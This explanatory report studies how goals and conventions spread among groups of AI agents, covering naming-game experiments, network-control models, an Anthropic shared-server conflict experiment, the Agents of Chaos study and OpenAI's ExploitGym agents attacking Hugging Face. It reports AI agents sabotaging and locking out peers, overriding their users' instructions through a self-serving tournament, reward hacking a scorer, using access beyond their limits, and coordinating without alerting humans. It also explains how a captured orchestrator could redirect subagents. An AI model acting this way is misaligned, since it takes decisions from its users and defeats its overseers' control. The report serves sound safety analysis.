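A model's favoured letter is the one that groups running it usually chose when they started without a convention. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the other letter abandoned it even with no committed agents. Llama 2 groups gave up their favoured letter only when two thirds of the agents, a majority, were committed. With too few committed agents, a group stayed in a mixed state. Earlier experiments with people had put the threshold for changing a convention at about 25%.

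These counts are rough because they come from only 10 runs per test, or 3 for Llama 3, whose agents also remembered three meetings instead of five. All four models are long out of date. The table is better evidence that a threshold exists, and that it depends on which convention the minority is trying to replace, than of where the threshold lies for a current model.

### A dispute and a replication

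Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may be reproducing the known result from descriptions of naming games in their training data. When they showed the prompt to a range of models, most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the rule for updating an agent's memory after a match makes agreement unsurprising.

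The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that if agents simply kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. It adds that a memorised script can't easily explain the effect of committed minorities, since the standard advice is to stick with a winning convention and these agents gave theirs up. The reply is good on the minority results, because the prompt doesn't mention a minority, but less convincing on the first result, that groups converge, because many models predicted it.

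Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve small open models. Ten of the twelve usually formed a convention. He tested committed minorities of 10% to 40% on nine of those:

| Smallest tested minority that overturned the convention in at least half of runs | Models |
|---|---|
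| 20% | 2 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 40% | 3 |
| None up to 40% | 2 |

Bin Tareaf also found that much of the agreement came from preferences the agents already shared. In his main test, every agent saw the names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, the agents still agreed every time with seven of the eight models, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. This doesn't undermine Flint Ashery and colleagues' result, because they had already shuffled the letters they used as names. But small changes to the prompt could matter more than the minority did. Describing the agent's character in a table instead of a sentence stopped one model, Phi-3, from forming conventions at all.

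### Where the committed agents sit

In these experiments any agent could meet any other, so no agent's position gave it an advantage. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave agents fixed neighbours instead. Three researchers from the original study also worked on this one, so it extends the earlier work rather than independently checking it. To simulate 10,000 agents with less computation, the researchers replaced live models with tables of the probability that each of four models would choose a word after any given history.

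In their most uneven network, most agents had only a few neighbours, while a few agents, the hubs, had up to 100. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on where they were:

| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed | Mean share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 9% |
| Random | 16% | 21% |
| Agents with the fewest neighbours | 35% | 37% |

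Differences in the number of links may explain why these minorities needed different sizes to succeed. The best-connected 2.5% of agents average about 55 links, compared with 8.6 for the whole network, so they account for about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents also account for about 16%, and the least-connected 35%, with four or five links each, account for about 17%. On these medians, a minority succeeded when it took up about a sixth of the places in the meetings, whichever agents it consisted of. For someone trying to change what a peer network does, how many conversations their supporters take part in may therefore matter more than how many supporters they have.

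These hubs are well-connected peers, whereas an orchestrator's subagents have been told to follow it. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how easily a captured orchestrator could redirect a system. It is more relevant to a peer that has gained influence informally, such as the one that wrote the council's task list.

Fewer links can also help a group agree. When choosing between one particular pair of words, large groups of simulated Llama agents never settled on either word if any agent could meet any other, but always settled on one if each agent had four fixed neighbours.

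A group that resists a direct change of convention may accept it in two steps. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of committed agents needed to switch a group from one name to another, for every pair of names in a set. In groups of agents running one model, a minority of 3% could switch everyone from one name to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Going through a third name sometimes required fewer committed agents than the direct change, or made an otherwise impossible change possible. However, fewer than 10% of the two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

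### Why a name is weaker than a goal

A convention, as these researchers use the term, settles a choice between equally good actions. It doesn't matter whether everyone says Q or M as long as they all say the same letter. Every agent had the same goal throughout the game, which was to earn points. The minority changed which letter the agents used to pursue that goal, but didn't change the goal.

The points didn't even favour switching at first. In the Claude group with five committed agents, an ordinary agent had 23 possible partners, of whom 18 still used the old letter. Keeping that letter was worth an average of 67 points a meeting, and being the first to switch was worth −17:

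keep: (18 × 100 − 5 × 50) / 23 ≈ 67

switch: (5 × 100 − 18 × 50) / 23 ≈ −17

An agent that knew all this would have kept the old letter until half its partners had changed. The agents may have switched because they thought they had only one partner. When the original team asked a range of models about the prompt, all of them said it described a two-player game. In such a game, it makes sense to switch letters when your partner does. Agents in a working system usually know how many other agents there are and who sent each message, so a few agents that never switch might have less effect.

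For the result to carry over to goals, agents would need a reason to match one another, or a habit of copying one another without a reason. The five agents writing the council's report have separate topics, so the agent on legal powers gains nothing by adopting the aim of the agent on shop takings. The new goal would also have to be about as acceptable to the agents as the old one, and the old one would have to fade. In the naming game, five meetings are enough to push the old letter out of an agent's memory, whereas the old goal stays in an agent's system prompt for as long as the agent runs. In the trading simulation, GPT-5.1 kept to its system prompt in every run where a user's message contradicted it.

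Some evidence suggests that social pressure also affects decisions with real content. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that repeated discussion could lead a group to adopt the majority's view even when the moderator initially opposed it. Agents also dropped plans that met the required standards after a colleague with apparent authority preferred something else. But the pressure came from a majority or an apparent superior, so these tests don't show that a small group of equals could have the same effect. Agents do sometimes adopt one another's aims, as when a group of agents at OpenAI joined a shared project that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

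### Ten agents that average their neighbours

A simple model separates the effect of topology from the quirks of any language model. Suppose each of ten agents has a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far it has moved from the old goal (shop takings) to the new one (visitor numbers). All start at 0. In each round, every agent changes its number to the average of its neighbours' numbers, unless someone has fixed it.

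In a star network, the clerk fixes the hub at 1. The hub is the only neighbour of each of the other nine agents, so they all reach 1 in a single round.

In a fully connected network, the clerk fixes one peer at 1. Each of the other nine now has eight ordinary neighbours and one fixed neighbour. If the ordinary agents are at *x*, their next position is:

*x*′ = (8*x* + 1) / 9

The distance to the new goal is 1 − *x*, and each round multiplies it by 8/9. It is 5.3% after 25 rounds and 4.7% after 26, so the group takes 26 rounds to get within 5% of the goal.

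The star is slower if the clerk fixes a subagent instead of the hub. The change has to pass from that subagent to the hub before it reaches the others, so the same progress takes two rounds instead of one, and it takes 52 rounds for everyone to come within 5%. The forged board minutes in Project Vend took a similar route, from the shopkeeper up to its manager.

The star network's speed is just as useful to an attacker, because a captured hub moves all nine subagents to a bad goal in one round. If the attacker captures one peer in the fully connected network instead, the others move about 45% of the way to the bad goal in five rounds, so a person has some time to notice. But a correction sent through one peer spreads just as slowly.

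If two peers in the fully connected network are fixed, one at 0 and the other at 1, the remaining eight settle at 0.5. More generally, with *a* agents fixed at 1 and *b* fixed at 0, the rest settle at *a* / (*a* + *b*). The clerk therefore can't fully correct the group while one agent stays fixed at the old goal. Two fixed agents on the clerk's side would move the others only two thirds of the way to the new goal if one agent stayed fixed at the old one.

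In the averaging model, one fixed agent eventually wins over everyone if nobody opposes it, so there is no threshold. In the naming game, an agent can't move a ninth of the way from Q to M, so a minority that is too small never gets the group to switch. Real goals could be of either kind. For example, an agent can divide its effort between takings and visitor numbers, but it has to either delete a file or keep it.

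The model also assumes that agents have no attachment to the old goal. Suppose each ordinary agent gives 90% of the weight to its neighbours and 10% to standing instructions that still favour the old goal. Under a fixed hub, the subagents settle at 0.9. In the fully connected network with one fixed peer, the others satisfy:

*x* = 0.9 × (8*x* + 1) / 9

This gives *x* = 0.5, so a 10% attachment to the old instructions stops a lone peer halfway. The instructions have a larger effect here because each peer also hears from eight others that read them. To change a peer network's goal, editing the standing instructions would work better than relying on one persuasive member.

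### One common goal or nine separate ones

In control theory, the study of steering systems with outside signals, pinning control means holding a few members of a network to a target state and relying on the links to bring the others along. *Pinning-Controllability of Complex Networks* explains this method, and *Pinning Complex Networks by a Single Controller* (2007) studies the extreme case of only one controller. One fixed agent is enough in the averaging model because its influence reaches every other agent, directly or through others, and the target is the same for all of them.

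*Cost and Effects of Pinning Control for Network Synchronization* (2007) reports that in some networks, pinning members with fewer links seems more efficient than pinning hubs. The advantage of pinning hubs in Passaro and colleagues' naming games therefore isn't a general rule for networks.

Bringing every agent to a different state is harder. A network is structurally controllable if outside signals can move its members to any combination of states, for almost any strengths of the links. The usual model is:

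d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

Here *x* lists the agents' states, *A* contains the strengths of the links between them, *u* contains the outside signals, and *B* specifies which agents receive those signals. Agents that need their own outside signal are called driver nodes. The review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) credits the theorem for counting them to a 2011 paper by Liu, Slotine and Barabási. *Optimality of Fast Matching Algorithms for Random Networks* (2015) gives it in this form:

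driver nodes = max{1, *n* − |*M*\*|}

The network has *n* members, and |*M*\*| is the number of links in its maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two start at the same member and no two end at the same member.

In a star of ten agents where the hub links to the other nine, the matching can contain only one link because they all start at the hub. The formula gives 10 − 1 = 9 driver nodes, which are the hub and eight of the nine subagents. If the subagents also influence the hub, the number falls to eight.

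This is because all the subagents receive the same signal. If two subagents respond to the hub equally strongly and both start at 0, they always move together, so the hub cannot bring one to 3 and the other to 7. If the second responds twice as strongly, it always moves twice as far, which still rules out most combinations.

This count depends on the model's assumptions. If each subagent's state also affects how that subagent changes, and this effect differs between subagents, the matching can use these self-links and one driver node is enough. The theorem also gives one driver node for a fully connected network, but only if the links have suitably different strengths. In the averaging example the strengths are all equal, so peers that start with equal states continue to have equal states.

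An orchestrator can avoid the star's limit by sending subagents different signals, such as telling one to count visitors and another to check the council's legal powers. In the model, this is like having nine separate outside signals, although the clerk still gives only one instruction. Unless it assigns each agent a part by name, a shared brief such as "collect visitor numbers" is closer to the ordinary hub, because it gives every agent the same goal.

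This helps the clerk only if all nine messages are correct. A captured orchestrator can also split a bad goal across separate messages, so that each subagent's own task looks harmless to it.

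## Three agents with contradictory instructions on one server

Anthropic's August 2026 study, which also covers the swarms that built games, includes an experiment in which three agents each had an instruction that conflicted with the other two. To give way, an agent had to give up something a user had asked for, whereas agents in the naming games could switch letters without doing so.

The researchers gave each of three copies of the same Claude model its own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran a backend, the part of an application that users don't see, written in the programming language Python. One agent had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model they tested and observed each run for four hours. Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real-world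 use inspired the experiment.

### From sabotage to truce

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and programs, protected their own work and disguised some of what they were doing. TechRadar's headline, *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, is a little unfair, because something really was undoing their work. They mistakenly attributed this to hostility, when an agent following a different instruction would have had the same effect.

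Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to go on.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going after four hours.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled most of theirs within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

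That figure describes only how the runs ended. Anthropic also counted as truces some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. It found that Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. A more capable agent can take forceful action sooner, so a good record of truces doesn't mean a model is safe to leave on a shared server.

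Truces became possible when the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many of these runs, they apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly". Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

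It isn't clear where the newer models' restraint comes from. Someone who shared Anthropic's study on the forum LessWrong wondered whether the restraint had emerged by itself or the company was deliberately training for cooperation. If it comes from training, the details matter, because an agent could learn to get along with other agents at its user's expense.

The results also don't show how common such conflicts are. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers created the contradiction themselves and gave the agents full administrative access to the server.

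### A contest that two users lost

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and to let the winner take over the codebase.

In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for an objective test that the others would accept. In its reasoning, it predicted that "Rust likely wins such a bake-off" and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure because it gives the answer you want. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions.

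An accurate performance test can still lead to the wrong choice of language. Suppose the Rust version handles 9,000 requests a second, the Go version 7,000 and the TypeScript version 4,000. If the application never gets more than 500 requests a second and the company's programmers know only TypeScript, choosing Rust adds speed the company can't use and leaves it with a backend its staff can't maintain. The user who asked for TypeScript may have known this without putting it in the instruction.

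The categories Anthropic used describe relations between the agents. For the three users, the endings differ in another way:

| Ending | Likely effect on the three instructions | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One goes ahead and two are blocked | The agent that locked the others out |
| Passivity | One goes ahead and two lapse | The agents that gave up |
| Truce with a request for a human | All three wait | A person, if anyone answers |
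| Truce with a tournament | One goes ahead and two lapse | The agents, under their own rule |
| Not settled | None is reliably in place | Nobody |

A tournament therefore leaves the users in much the same position as a lockout does, but it causes far less damage. Counting both kinds of truce together hides whether the agents returned the decision to people or made it for them.

### Sensible compromise or unauthorised change

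There is a reasonable case for the tournament. The agents couldn't replace one backend with three different ones, so at least two users were going to be disappointed. All three users presumably wanted a working application, and a continuing fight could have left them without one. Anthropic argues that agents should look beyond the literal instruction. Someone who asks an agent to buy shoes also cares about the size and the price, even if the request mentions neither. Similarly, a user who asks for a Go backend probably doesn't want the agent to wreck a colleague's work to get it. The agents chose a test that anyone could check, and the losing agents kept to the agreement.

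The objection to the trade is that the agents had no right to make it. The Go agent had permission to migrate a backend to Go, and perhaps to stop when this became impossible, but its user had never told it that another language would be acceptable if it ran faster. A further objection applies to the Rust agent, which proposed the test expecting to win it. *The Agents Called a Truce* objects that the power to accept the finished work had passed from the users to the agents as a group.

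The objection is stronger if the agents could have reached their users. They could still have built and tested all three versions, then sent the results to the users and waited. The decision would have been slower, but the tournament's other benefits would have remained. If nobody was available and the application was failing, a temporary choice would have been easier to defend, provided the agents kept the other versions and told all three users what they had done.

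Anthropic, too, sees a tension between wanting agents that can make important decisions without supervision and wanting them to stop and defer to a person when a situation is ambiguous. The tournament is a particularly awkward case because the agents behaved well towards each other, so a person watching only for sabotage would have had no reason to step in.

Asking for a human avoids the problem of authority, but in these runs the agents decided when to ask, and some asked only after a fight. The commentary proposes that the surrounding software stop the agents and call a person whenever instructions conflict or agents keep overwriting each other's work. Ordinary software can detect repeated overwriting fairly easily, but conflicting instructions are harder to detect unless something can read all of them.

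### What an orchestrator would have seen

If all three requests had gone through one orchestrator, it could have compared them before any agent started work, seen that they specified three different target languages for the same backend, and asked which one was right. No agent would have had to infer from damage to its work that there was a competing agent.

The orchestrator would still have had to notice the contradiction and take it to someone with the authority to resolve it. If it had picked Rust itself, it would have overridden two users as the tournament did, only sooner and with less evidence. Those users might also have had more trouble discovering the override, since the Go and TypeScript agents would never have started and there would have been no conflict to investigate.

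The commentary argues that an orchestrator can prevent such conflicts only if it has real control, such as the power to cancel tasks, and not just a title. It says this is why appointing a "CEO" made little difference in Anthropic's game project. That explanation is plausible, but the game project had no CEO with stronger powers for comparison. Project Vend also suggests that power over a subordinate isn't enough, since Seymour Cash could refuse discounts but still gave way to forged board minutes.

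An orchestrator doesn't have to do the checking either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends that agents pass each other structured forms instead of free text. In its example, an assistant uses free text to ask a booking agent for a flight to Sydney, and the booking agent guesses the departure airport and seat class, getting both wrong. If the request comes as a form, the booking agent can see that those fields are empty and asks for the missing details.

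The same idea would work for the backend if every request had to be made on a form naming the server, the target language and the person who authorised the change. Three forms with the same server and different languages would reveal the conflict, and a simple program could block any migration until someone had resolved it. All the requests need to pass through one place, which can be an orchestrator or a form.

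### Agents unsure whose instructions count

Each agent on Anthropic's server was supposed to obey one user. Agents in ordinary use may hear from many people, only some of whom are entitled to direct them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied six agents in this position for two weeks in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts and stored memories, and could use the chat service Discord and run commands on their own machines. Twenty AI researchers talked to them, and many tried to make them fail.

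Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got an agent called Ash to give him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the contents of nine unrelated emails.

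The agents' refusals often seemed to depend on what the request looked like rather than who was making it. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a non-owner a social security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked. Another agent, Doug, became suspicious when a non-owner asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner. It declined, but revealed the owner's private email address.

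In another case, a non-owner asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its whole email setup. It asked her twice to confirm, and she agreed both times. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. The email was still in the online mailbox. Ash was right to consult a human before a drastic step, but it consulted the person making the request instead of its owner. An agent's request for human help on Anthropic's shared server could go wrong in the same way if the first person to answer had no authority over the backend.

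The agents could also acquire new goals from one another. A non-owner told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other's messages. They continued for about an hour and began designing a protocol for coordinating agents, which neither owner had requested, before stopping by themselves. This was milder than the tournament because no user's instruction was lost, but the owners were paying for the computing.

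Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often failures happen. Their setup also went against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, because OpenClaw isn't meant for several users at once. The cases are still useful because they show that an agent has to know whom to defer to, as well as be willing to defer, and that it can't establish this from a name on a chat service.

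### One owner or several

Reid and colleagues sort systems by the rules that all interacting agents share. Under what they call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and accept a common set of rules, but each governs only its own agents. In an open environment, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents.

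Anthropic's experiment could represent any of these. Anthropic ran all three agents and could have stopped them at any time, but the agents had separate instructions and no information about a common superior. Suppose first that the three users work for the same company. They may disagree about the language, but their manager can choose one and redirect all three agents. An orchestrator would help because it would bring the disagreement to the manager before the agents acted on it.

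Suppose the users work for three companies that share the server. Each company may have its own orchestrator, which would receive a consistent request. The requests contradict only each other, so none of the three orchestrators would find the conflict in advance. The owner of the Go agent could stop that agent, but the other two would still conflict. An orchestrator shared by all three companies would work only if they had agreed to send their requests through it and accept its decisions.

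A company can also misjudge which situation it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a system designed to serve human customers may look as if one organisation governs all of it. If a customer sends an agent instead, the system includes an agent the organisation doesn't control.

Interviews with businesses suggest that few organisations had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026. But agents working for different people in one organisation could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. These agents can interfere with each other even if nobody designed them to work together, and there may be no orchestrator above them.

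If the agents have different owners, the owners can agree on rules before the agents start. They could allow only one migration at a time, name a person from each company to settle disputes, and withhold the administrative access that let the agents lock each other out. They could even decide that the fastest version wins, in which case the agents would run the same tournament as the Mythos 5 agents did, but with the consent of the users whose versions lost.

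## Coordinators among the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents at once. It owned all of them, so it didn't have to settle whose instructions counted, as companies that share a server do. Even so, about 1,200 of the agents joined a collective project that nobody at OpenAI had assigned, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack broke OpenAI's limits on whom the agents could contact and which systems they could use.

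METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### Isolated agents and a shared board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. Each agent had its own task, and its instructions allowed it to use only the flaw they specified. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, like the independent agents in the scaling study, so the design had no orchestrator and no links between agents. The topology that operated was very different:

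| | Designed arrangement | Operating arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between agents | None | A shared message board |
| Source of an agent's work | Its task instructions | Its task instructions and requests from other agents |
| Aim | Exploit one specified flaw | Find a way for every agent to get a passing score |
| Who could redirect an agent | OpenAI's researchers | The researchers, and any agent it was willing to follow |

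Between 8 and 13 July, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the board. The 1,200 agents on the board would have been 6% of the total even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000, so most agents apparently never joined. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Both models ran with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

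### How the assigned tasks gave way

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted the first message, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. At first, they mostly asked one another for help, and some agents with identical tasks formed teams. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to fool the test's scorer. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face.

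Impossible tasks played a large part in this. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been possible, but the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

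Agents with different tasks had little use for each other's solutions. But they all expected to face the same scorer, so they had a common interest in finding a general way to get a passing score.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how each of them had reached its answer and reject any that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and within hours the agents had worked out answers that the real scorer would have accepted. The agent that started the board passed the mistaken belief on to its successor along with its notes, and hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get past the nonexistent check.

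The attack grew out of this project because agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems might hold clues about the scorer. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
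| Access or tools that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's report describes the agents mainly as looking for solutions. METR's analysis found that about 60% of this group were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check the labels in detail, and an agent could want another agent's record for either purpose, so the two accounts differ less than the percentages suggest.

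OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This description covers two changes in the agents' goals. First, agents with impossible tasks stopped trying to exploit the specified flaw and tried to get a passing score by any means, which researchers call reward hacking. Some then put the group's progress ahead of their own score. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack reasoned that even if it found nothing for its own task, it had plenty of budget left and could "help broader ecosystem". This second change is harder to correct, because an agent might keep working toward the group's goal even after its own task is fixed.

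### Agents that risked their own tasks

Agents in the group learned some things about the scorer and the test's software only because others ran what METR calls self-risking experiments. An agent that ran one would probably fail its own task or crash. METR believes these experiments let the group reach milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

Many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose. They had seen an answer they weren't supposed to have, called themselves "poisoned" and assumed that the scorer would disqualify them. Others had almost used up their budgets. The main coordinator made some long-running agents into recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and sometimes put heavy pressure on them.

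A simple calculation shows why the belief mattered. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing its own task and would give that up by running the experiment. The experiment would raise the chance of success for each of *N* other agents by *q*. If the agent values another agent's success at *w* times its own, it should volunteer when:

*wNq* > *p*

With 300 other agents and a gain of 0.1 percentage points for each, *Nq* is 0.3. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would then volunteer only if *w* were above 1.67, meaning it cared more about another agent's success than its own. An agent that put its own chance at 1% would volunteer if *w* were above 0.03. Agents that believed they were disqualified therefore needed to care only slightly about the others to volunteer. Since the check didn't exist, many of them were giving up a task they could have passed.

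One agent promised to run an experiment, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent decided to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment. But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from its own more ambitious version after estimating that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

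### A coordinator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, an agent called PHASEONE[big] arrived. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The older agent gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that it could take over. PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate rather than do everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

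METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments to other agents, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

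PHASEONE[big] owed its position to its predecessor's notes, its large budget and the other agents' willingness to accept its assignments. The peer in the council that wrote the whole task list gained authority in a similar way. But PHASEONE[big] had much less control than an ordinary orchestrator. Other agents sent about 90% of the assignments, and they could all return to the tasks OpenAI had given them.

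Its part in the attack was also small. After the attack began, it sent some assignments to find a route to the test's own software, but seemed to drop the effort when other agents found none. METR identified 11 other agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and several of them divided the work into "lanes".

More agents seem to have joined because of news of a success than because of orders. After one agent showed that it could obtain data from Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within a day. Only a quarter of the agents in the classified group cited an assignment or division of labour. Unlike the committed minorities in the naming games, which could influence others only by persisting, the early attackers had a successful result to show.

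METR counted 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas and 3,810 that coordinated work, which fits this explanation. Simple text rules sorted the messages and probably missed some orders, but those misses are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The agents used the board mainly to share knowledge, but also to run several overlapping chains of command.

### HOLD, VETO and STOP

The agents developed their own rules for managing shared resources. An agent could "own" a resource and decide who could change it. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to object to a proposed action, and STOP to call for work to end.

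These rules sometimes worked well. When a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. The teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate and left the file in its care.

An agent could also veto an action on ethical grounds. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected to deceiving a researcher was apparently the same one whose discoveries had made the break-in at the company possible.

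Objections seldom stopped the group, partly because the rules existed to keep agents from spoiling one another's work. Agents normally used a VETO to question whether an action would harm the project, and few used one to question the project itself. Agents also treated silence as consent. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no vetoes and went ahead.

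An agent that objected to the whole attack could withdraw but could not stop the others. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines but kept using its illegitimate access. Neither decision restrained the other agents. Many agents knew that the attack was outside their instructions, and some took the group's behaviour as a reason to continue. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

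The agents had come to treat the board itself as an authority. One agent noticed that no HOLD covered some access it had obtained, and concluded that it was free to explore. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report but didn't look for one. In Anthropic's shared-server experiment, by contrast, many agents asked for a human once they understood the conflict.

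The agents also had trouble telling who had issued an order, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages digitally. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. A valid signature could show which agent had issued a STOP, but not whether that agent had the authority to do so.

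### After the coordinators' runs ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All 11 main attack coordinators were gone by early that morning. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The timing doesn't show that losing the coordinators caused the group's decline, because many other agents stopped at the same moment. That would have reduced activity whoever was in charge. The attack had also failed to produce anything useful about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended together, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline.

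Some evidence also suggests that the group could replace its coordinators. On 13 July another agent, CDA23, became an important organiser of a renewed effort against OpenAI's own systems, and perhaps of what remained of the attack on Hugging Face. The renewed effort gained administrator access to the service that hosted the board. To test this fairly, researchers could stop only the coordinators in some runs and the same number of randomly chosen agents in others, then compare how much of the project survived.

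The shared records outlasted the agents that wrote them. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing scheme. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access using material the earlier agents had left behind.

Erasing the agents' messages didn't stop them from using a board again either. Agents were using an earlier board when OpenAI replaced the affected system on 6 July and erased their messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board. The impossible tasks were still in the test, and the internal model had trained during the months when earlier boards existed.

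OpenAI could have stopped the runs earlier. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When OpenAI investigated the outage that followed in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand why the board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

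OpenAI halted ExploitGym on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI plans tools that can halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once. It also claims, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

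### Six days on site

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start of the period as 26 June, but nearly everything it read dates from 7 July or later. The earlier boards in training, the later activity against OpenAI's systems and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that it marked any important removals that aren't otherwise clear from the text.

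The restricted scope matters most for understanding where the behaviour came from and how it ended, while the records are better for what happened in between. After two visits with partial data, the investigators received a much larger set of transcripts, which they estimate covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

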